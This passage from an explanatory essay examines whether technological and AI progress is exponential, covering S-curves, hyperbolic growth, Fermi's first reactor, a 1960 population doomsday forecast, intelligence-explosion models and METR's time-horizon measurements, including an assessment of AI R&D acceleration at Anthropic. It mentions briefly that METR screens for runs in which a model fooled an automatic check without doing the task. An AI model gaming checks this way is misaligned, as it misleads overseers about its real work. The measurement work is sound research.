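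- Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold from its level at the time. Nvidia's largest chip had 7 billion transistors in 2012, and in 2024 the company put 104 billion on a single piece of silicon, about 15 times as many. The doubling time had lengthened from two years to about three, so Modis was right about a slowdown but wrong about the ceiling.
- He thought that internet use had already peaked at 72% of Americans and would level off at 33% outside the United States and Europe, at least until poorer countries built the infrastructure. More than 90% of Americans are now online, along with about two-thirds of people in the rest of the world.
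- He found that an S-curve fitted American GDP three times better than an exponential, and that the economy had almost reached the midpoint. Past the midpoint, each decade should add less output than the one before. The economy added more in the ten years after 2012 than in the ten years before.

Modis put the turning point too close to the present and the ceiling too low, which are the errors that Sandberg and colleagues describe. He is surely right that every trend ends, but his method failed to predict when.

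In a later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis returned to his earlier forecast about milestones in history. An exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. The result depends on who chooses the milestones, which was also the trouble with Kurzweil's charts. Someone else might well count the neural-network programs of the 2010s as a milestone.

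### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection to the law in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They granted that hardware had improved exponentially but pointed out that human-level AI also needs software. They thought that people would need a deep scientific understanding of the mind before they could write that software, and that science doesn't advance on a schedule.

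They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". According to *Existential risk from AI*, a set of notes on such arguments, they believed that each step towards understanding a natural system requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Their example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

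In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, its outline of the article, the research group AI Impacts objects that Allen doesn't measure how fast brain science or AI was moving, or how far either had to go. Without both measures, slow progress doesn't imply that the singularity won't arrive by 2045. One of Allen's premises has also held up poorly, because AI companies made most of their progress by training large networks on text and other data, with only a limited understanding of how brains or even their own models work. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but AI developers mostly avoided it.

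In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post with long extracts from both sides, includes Kurzweil's reply to the remark that such laws "work until they don't". He compared his law with the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thought technology projects average out in the same way.

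The comparison with a gas makes the law look more reliable than it is. The average behavior of a gas is predictable because even a small bottle contains more than 10^20 molecules that move almost independently. The history of computing contains only five paradigms, and engineers do not work independently, since they copy each other's ideas and lose their funding in the same recessions. In the Farmer and Lafond data, averaging gives a usable trend, but the forecast errors grow with each year ahead.

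### Research that needs ever more people

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, and measured both. The growth rate for Moore's law had stayed at about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but the number of researchers needed to achieve it had risen more than 18-fold. Research productivity had therefore fallen by nearly 7% a year, halving every decade. The economists also found that research productivity had declined in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

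This is compatible with Kurzweil's charts. Steady exponential growth in output can depend on exponential growth in effort, and it will slow once companies can no longer keep doubling the effort. If chip companies had stopped adding researchers, and if research gets harder the further a technology has advanced, as Bloom's team propose, the figures above imply a 14-fold improvement over the next ten years instead of 32-fold, and 80-fold over twenty years instead of 1,024-fold. Progress would never reach a ceiling, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

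Kurzweil's model already includes rising spending, but he expected it to shorten the doubling time. Bloom's team found that chip companies needed to spend more just to keep the doubling time constant.

### The gap between one S-curve and the next

Kurzweil's main answer to all these critics is that they have mistaken one paradigm for the whole trend. When Lanier questioned his choice of points, Kurzweil replied that adding more computers to the chart reveals "a cascade of 'S-curves'", one for each technical approach. He accepts that physics sets an eventual limit, but in 2001 he expected that computing wouldn't come near it for a couple of centuries.

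A chain of S-curves forms an exponential only if the next curve is ready when the last one flattens. Suppose each paradigm improves performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, in 20 years. With no gap between paradigms, the average doubling time is two years. It rises to four years if engineers need another 20 years to find each successor, and to seven if they need 50. Kurzweil's model doesn't determine the length of the gap, which depends on what successors there are to find.

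Computing may have been lucky to have its next technology ready early. Physicists at Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in 1947, when vacuum-tube computers had hardly begun and about a decade before anyone needed a replacement for them. In DNA sequencing, the wait between two generations of machines lasted about three years. Airlines have been waiting for a faster replacement for the jet airliner since Concorde, and rockets, which already existed, don't suit them. Modis adds that a series of S-curves also has a ceiling, because the small curves together form a larger S-curve.

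Kurzweil concedes that his exponentials will level off, but only after the Singularity, so he and Modis disagree mainly about dates. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) regard such disputes as philosophical disagreements about how technology develops, which expertise in any one technology can't settle.

### Levelling off above or below the threshold

A slowdown defeats the argument for sudden catastrophe only if it comes soon enough. The S-curve equation shows how soon that is. If the threshold for harm lies at a fraction f of the ceiling, an S-curve that starts far below the ceiling reaches it later than the matching exponential by

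log2(1 / (1 − f))

doubling times.

| Threshold as a share of the ceiling | Delay, in doubling times |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 6.6 |
| Over 100% | The technology never reaches it |

A technology that doubles every year at first and levels off at twice the dangerous level becomes dangerous one year later than it would without a ceiling. A ceiling prevents the harm only if it is below the dangerous level, and delays it by much only if it is barely above. In the worked example, the technology reaches a threshold of 500 in the tenth year with the lower ceiling and in the ninth with the higher one. If the threshold were 5,000, the technology would never reach it with the lower ceiling, but nobody could have known that from the first six years of measurements.

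A pause between two S-curves gives people more time, sometimes decades. It can also mislead them. The price of DNA sequencing was flat for the three years before 2015 and then fell again, so anyone who had concluded that it had reached its lowest point would have been wrong.

Some trends have stopped before reaching the threshold, and others after passing it. Nuclear power levelled off long before it could replace coal, so that benefit was lost. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1958, but by then they could already carry an infected passenger to another continent before symptoms appeared. The largest nuclear weapons stopped growing in 1961, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

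## Feedback and growth faster than exponential

Feedback can make growth faster than exponential. If the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Some researchers expect AI capabilities to grow this way once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. If they are right, even people who correctly extrapolate the exponential trend will expect the change later than it comes.

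### Doublings that get shorter

One equation covers slowing, steady and accelerating growth:

x' = c · x^(1+a)

Here x' is the amount x gains per unit of time, c is a constant, and a is the strength of the extra feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of c · x^a. If a is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If a is negative, the growth rate falls as x gets larger. If a is positive, growth is hyperbolic, the kind Kurzweil's milestone charts turned out to show.

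To find how long hyperbolic growth can last, follow x^(−a), which shrinks as x grows. It changes at the rate

−a · x^(−a−1) · x' = −a · c

which is constant. So x^(−a) falls in a straight line. It reaches zero, which means that x reaches infinity, after a time

L = 1 / (a · c · x^a)

Each time x doubles, the time left shrinks by a factor of 2^(−a). The doubling itself used up the difference, so the current doubling time T equals L · (1 − 2^(−a)), and

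L = T / (1 − 2^(−a))

T is a fixed share of L, so it also shrinks with every doubling, to 2^(−a) times its previous value. Each case in the table starts with a doubling time of one year.

| Feedback a | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until the formula breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 107% | 13.9 years | never |
| 0 | 100% | 10 years | never |
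| 0.1 | 93% | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years | 2 years |

When a is 1, the time left is only twice as long as the next doubling will take. A quantity that has just taken a century to double would have a century left.

Exactly exponential growth is the boundary between growth whose doubling time lengthens and growth whose doubling time shrinks, and early data are seldom enough to tell which side a trend is on. The first three doublings take 2.8 years when a is 0.1 and 3.2 years when it is −0.1, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. Kurzweil's double exponential also has a shrinking doubling time, but it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

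No physical quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic formula must stop holding by the critical date, when it predicts an infinite value. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes how hyperbolic growth in finite systems normally meets friction long before that date and turns into an S-curve.

### The first nuclear reactor

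A nuclear chain reaction is a simple example of a feedback threshold. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reproduction factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If it is 0.99, every chain dies out, and a chain that starts with one fission contains about 100 on average. If it is 1.01, the number of fissions per generation doubles about every 70 generations while the factor stays at that level. This growth is exponential, not hyperbolic, but a 2% increase in the factor is enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

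In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the physicist Enrico Fermi (1952) described how his group approached the threshold in late 1942. In a squash court at the University of Chicago, they stacked layers of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, and the group measured how much the growing pile multiplied them.

| Layers built | Neutron intensity at the centre | Squared radius divided by intensity |
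|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | |

The intensity nearly tripled between the 51st layer and the 54th, so the threshold would have looked sudden from the intensity alone. Fermi instead used the ratio in the last column. If the reproduction factor of the material were exactly 1, intensity would rise with the square of the pile's radius and the ratio would stay constant. The ratio fell steadily, and by extending the line to zero he found that the pile would become self-sustaining at about the 56th layer. Well before then, the builders put in strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. They knew from theory which quantity to plot, an advantage that forecasters of new technologies usually lack.

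On 2 December, George Weil drew the last cadmium rod out in steps while a physicist stood by with an axe, ready to cut a rope and release an emergency rod. After each step, according to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the neutron count climbed and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot and the count kept climbing. The reactor reached about half a watt. It ran for 28 minutes according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, or 4.5 minutes according to Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015).

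With all the cadmium removed, the reproduction factor was about 1.0006, and Fermi measured the power doubling once a minute. A typical neutron in such a reactor causes the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron had been that quick, the power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds, or about fifty times a minute.

The difference comes from a small share of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission fragments. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, gives a 1942 measurement of about 1% of all neutrons. The modern figure is about 0.65%, with an average delay of some 13 seconds. These late neutrons raise the average generation time from 0.001 seconds to about 0.085. If each generation has 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last, the number doubles in a little over a minute and a half, fairly close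 to what Fermi saw.

A few late neutrons can set the pace because the prompt ones cannot keep the reaction going alone. If 0.65% of the neutrons are late and the total factor is 1.0006, the prompt ones alone give a factor of about 0.994. That is below the threshold, so the chain has to wait for the late ones. Fermi found that he could hold the power steady by hand, moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to correct for changes in air pressure. But at a total factor of 1.01, the prompt neutrons alone would give a factor of about 1.003. The power would then double in roughly a fifth of a second, too fast for any operator to respond.

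### Doomsday on a Friday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a hyperbolic forecast of world population in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve reaches infinity late in 2026, and the three gave the date as Friday 13 November. In the notation above, a is 1.01, so the time left is almost exactly twice the doubling time.

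Their explanation was that people communicate. Animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, but people can cooperate and share inventions, so a larger population might keep more of its members alive. The curve differed from the population estimates by only about 7% on average. They also calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the figures available in his day, compared with their own margin of error of five and a half years.

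| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

A little over 8 billion people were alive on Friday 13 November 2026. But for more than thirty years, the forecast had looked too low. Stuart Umpleby titled his 1987 update in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date.

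The failure had been visible much sooner in the growth rate, which peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while on the curve it kept rising. By the mid-1970s the population was growing more slowly than the curve, but it took two decades to lose the lead it had built up, so anyone who compared only the totals learned of the break about twenty years late.

Population growth slowed because birth rates fell faster than death rates. Women had about five children each in the 1960s and have a little over two now, as child deaths declined, more girls went to school and contraception spread. More people and more technology no longer meant faster growth. A physics blog, *End of the world in 2026?*, attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources, but that explanation would fit better if famine had stopped the growth, and death rates kept falling. Von Foerster's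 group had said that only a deliberate cut in family size, to just above two children, could stop the accelerating growth. Families came close to that number, mostly without the worldwide control system the group had imagined.

The episode is a reason to distrust predicted dates more than to doubt that feedback can accelerate growth. Population growth had sped up over many centuries, but a good fit to two thousand years of data could not show that the cause of the acceleration would last another ten years.

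### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good applied the idea of feedback to machines in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the Singularity, a name Kurzweil later adopted. According to Genewein and colleagues, in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, became the first to discuss hyperbolic growth in this setting.

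Good's argument establishes that there is a feedback loop, but feedback can die out, as a chain reaction does in a nuclear pile with a reproduction factor of 0.99. An explosion happens only if each round of improvement leads to a larger one, even though the easiest improvements have already been made.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when it does. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, asks whether progress in AI software could keep accelerating with a fixed number of computer chips and human researchers. He starts from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

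A' = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, A' its gain per unit of time, R the amount of research, and δ a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Suppose for a moment that AIs do all the research. If better technology lets the same chips do more of it, so that R rises in proportion to A^η, the equation becomes

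A' = constant · A^(1 + λη − β)

which has the same form as x' = c · x^(1+a), with a equal to λη − β. Growth is explosive if λη is greater than β. Put another way, each doubling of all the research done so far must more than double the research that the same chips can do. The number of doublings it brings, λη/β, is the efficiency return, and it has to exceed 1.

In Tadepalli's model, AIs never do quite all the research, so an explosion requires growth in both their efficiency and their capability, the share of research tasks they can do at all. If efficiency rises much faster than capability, the tasks left to people limit total research. With his central estimate of how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, AIs that can do half the tasks could raise total research at most about sixfold, however many of them there were. If they could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling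 would be about 370-fold. Capability gains alone can't sustain an explosion either, because they would only spread a fixed stock of chips over more tasks. The returns for both efficiency and capability must exceed 1, and the smaller return sets the long-run pace.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. He combines the time horizon's growth since 2023 with data on how long different tasks take people, and counts only the 46% of the growth that comes from better software. The capability return comes out at 3.45, while the efficiency return is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

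That 1.07 depends heavily on how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Tadepalli pools four estimates of this rate, and dividing each by the growth in research staff, which he puts at about 2.4-fold a year, gives very different results.

| Evidence on efficiency | Yearly gain | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
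| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image-recognition programs to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the size of the model or training run | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range that covers the published evidence. An explosion required both the efficiency return and the capability return to be above 1. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of the simulations, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%, so an explosion occurred in 49%. In 37%, only the efficiency return fell short. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges he chose and the data are too rough for a precise figure. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

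Growth just past the threshold could be hard to tell from a steady exponential for years. If the smaller return stayed at 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would take about 5% less time than the last, and the formula would break down only after 21 times as long as the first doubling took. With a return of 2.2, near the top of Tadepalli's range, it would break down in less than twice the time of the first doubling.

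### Chips and slow experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing that runs the AI researchers, and he names computing for experiments as one of the biggest possible bottlenecks it omits.

Including it could reverse his result. Suppose that experiments count for half of research input, and that computing for them has grown as fast as research staff. The extra chips would then account for part of the past gains in efficiency. With chips fixed, doubling the number of researchers would bring only about half as much progress, and the efficiency return would drop from 1.07 to 0.53. Published estimates of how well research labour can replace computing range from not at all to fairly easily,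 so the right size of this correction is not yet known.

There are several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, although this helps less if ideas have to be tested on the largest models. AIs might also become better than people at choosing which experiments to run. Tadepalli's model treats this "research taste" only as a gain in efficiency on one task, though it matters a great deal in some other forecasts. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, and they will go on buying chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing grows tenfold a year, with a factor of about three coming from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware and higher spending.

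Progress could therefore become much faster without any self-sustaining explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort is growing by about 4%. Once AI effort matches human effort, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They say AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, based on yearly growth of 2,400% and 4%. Measured in doublings per year, it is growing about 80 times faster. The forecast depends on the trends lasting until AIs match human researchers, and on research being held back by a lack of thinking.

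They accept that it often isn't. They expect the largest speed-ups in subjects that people can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics.

Slow experiments would restrain AI research much as delayed neutrons restrain a reactor. If AIs need the results of a three-month training run before they can make the next improvement, each round of the loop takes at least three months, however fast they think. But if reasoning and small tests alone gave a return above 1, the AIs would not have to wait for the long runs.

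## Whether AI progress is exponential

If AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, measurements of AI capabilities should show the acceleration. AI has better measurements than most technologies, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Some see steady exponential growth, some see a doubling time that is getting shorter, and a few see an S-curve that is already levelling off.

Much of the argument is about METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project have called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Most benchmarks can't show whether progress is exponential because their scores stop at 100%, whereas task length has no maximum and can keep doubling as long as models improve.

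### How METR builds the time horizon

METR chooses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors with about five years' experience do most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.

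The model then tries each task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which it fooled the automatic check without doing the job. Finally they fit this curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and β measures how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

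A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

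### From two seconds to twelve hours

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of many models. The table uses the new estimates where they exist. The figures for the two oldest models and for Claude Opus 4.6 are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

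| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
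| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The time horizon doubled a little over fourteen times in seven years, an average of once every six months. METR's estimates of the doubling time show that the pace changed over that period.

| Models released since | Doubling time, first set of tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
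| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Progress speeds up on both sets of tasks, but the gap between the columns is a reason for caution. Much of it comes from the change in tasks rather than the models. The enlarged set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

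A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that METR time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That spending can grow much faster than the total computing budget only while it is a small part of the budget.

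### When models outgrow the tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon from the task lengths at which it goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. If the model also succeeds at many of the longest tasks, there is little data to fix the upper end of the curve, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours.

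The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can leave their jobs for a month. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

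The most recent data are the noisiest, and they are also where the difference between steady and accelerating growth should show. In April, Lee thought nobody could tell whether the latest jump was real or a statistical artefact.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

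### Eight curves and four measures

To test for acceleration, researchers can plot progress on a logarithmic scale and compare a straight line with curves that bend upward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one data point and repeated. They preferred the curve with the smallest prediction errors, which is a harder test than fitting data already seen.

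They used four measures, and progress had accelerated on three of them:

- METR's time horizon
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- an index of mathematics tests

The fourth was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best.

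A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, best described each of the three that accelerated. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, that means one exponential gave way to another with a shorter doubling time, but not that the doubling time will keep shrinking. Several curves that bend upward continuously predicted almost as well, so the study doesn't establish how fast growth is now.

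The three measures that accelerated are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning. Progress in other work may not have sped up as much. The WeirdML result is weak evidence against a general acceleration, because Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. None of the eight curves levels off. The pair of lines could have shown a slowdown if the second had been shallower than the first, but the study didn't test an S-curve.

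### Inside Anthropic

AI companies' unreleased models are usually ahead of their public ones, so outsiders see any acceleration late. Between August and October 2026, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

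Anthropic's index is roughly logarithmic. Each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has corresponded to a rise of about five points on the original Epoch index. If that relation still holds, a score rising 1.9 times as fast means the time horizon doubles in about half the time.

METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty than the interval does. Its researchers think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and they would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They list reasons for an error in either direction:

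- The figure may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress in the earlier years may have been unusually slow.
- It may be too low because some growth rates were still rising, and because the index has sometimes understated gains in real use.

Including unreleased models affects the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

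AI's share of the speed-up is less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up, and thinks AI probably accounts for most of it. Infobae puts AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have been progressing at roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. But Ramez Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Spending on staff and experiments could have had this effect even if training computation grew no faster than before.

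Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor, especially if everyone is waiting for experiments to finish.

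METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that avoids the problem of self-reports. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

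Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning about Anthropic, because the company had the right to remove non-public information and cut more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements about the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

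The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused it. Even if AI did, a single doubling of the pace can't show whether each round of improvement will bring a larger one, which is the condition for an intelligence explosion. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

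### An S-curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from METR's numbers. It fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's turning point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

An S-curve is at half its ceiling when its growth begins to slow. Around the time the paper's curve reached that point, METR's time-horizon estimates were 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, five hours, is above that ceiling.

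The S-curve looked much better than the exponential because Ge and colleagues measured the error in squared minutes. A 50% miss on a model with a four-minute time horizon added 4 to the total error, while a 50% miss on one with a 173-minute horizon added about 7,500, so the fit depended almost entirely on the last few models. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage misses count equally, METR's original exponential explained 98% of the variation.

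Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model, with a turning point in November 2024, and one for reasoning, with a turning point on 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from the basic models were running out when reasoning arrived and kept total capability growing. Growth would continue only if another breakthrough followed.

METR's time horizons are too noisy above 16 hours to test directly whether the turning point came in June 2026. But the percentage growth rate on an S-curve falls well before the turning point, so progress on a roughly logarithmic index should have been slowing by the summer of 2026. METR instead found Anthropic's scores rising faster through October. This is evidence against the June date, though it covers only one company and one index.

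Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about several technologies whose effects multiply, each following its own S-curve, with evenly spaced turning points. In the simplest version, k components start out growing at the same rate, and the combined growth rate falls from k times that rate towards zero as they level off one after another. The growth rate of the time horizon instead rose after 2024, but a new component can raise the rate, as reasoning apparently did.

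METR replies that the early part of an S-curve reveals little about its ceiling, a difficulty Sandberg and colleagues also described. This is a good reason to reject a ceiling of 200 minutes, but it also means that METR's data cannot rule out a higher one. Ge and colleagues would probably accept that, since they considered continued exponential growth plausible and said they meant only to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

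### Nine minutes at Google

Naam's main objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published how often AI agents succeed at tasks inside the companies. From their figures, Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

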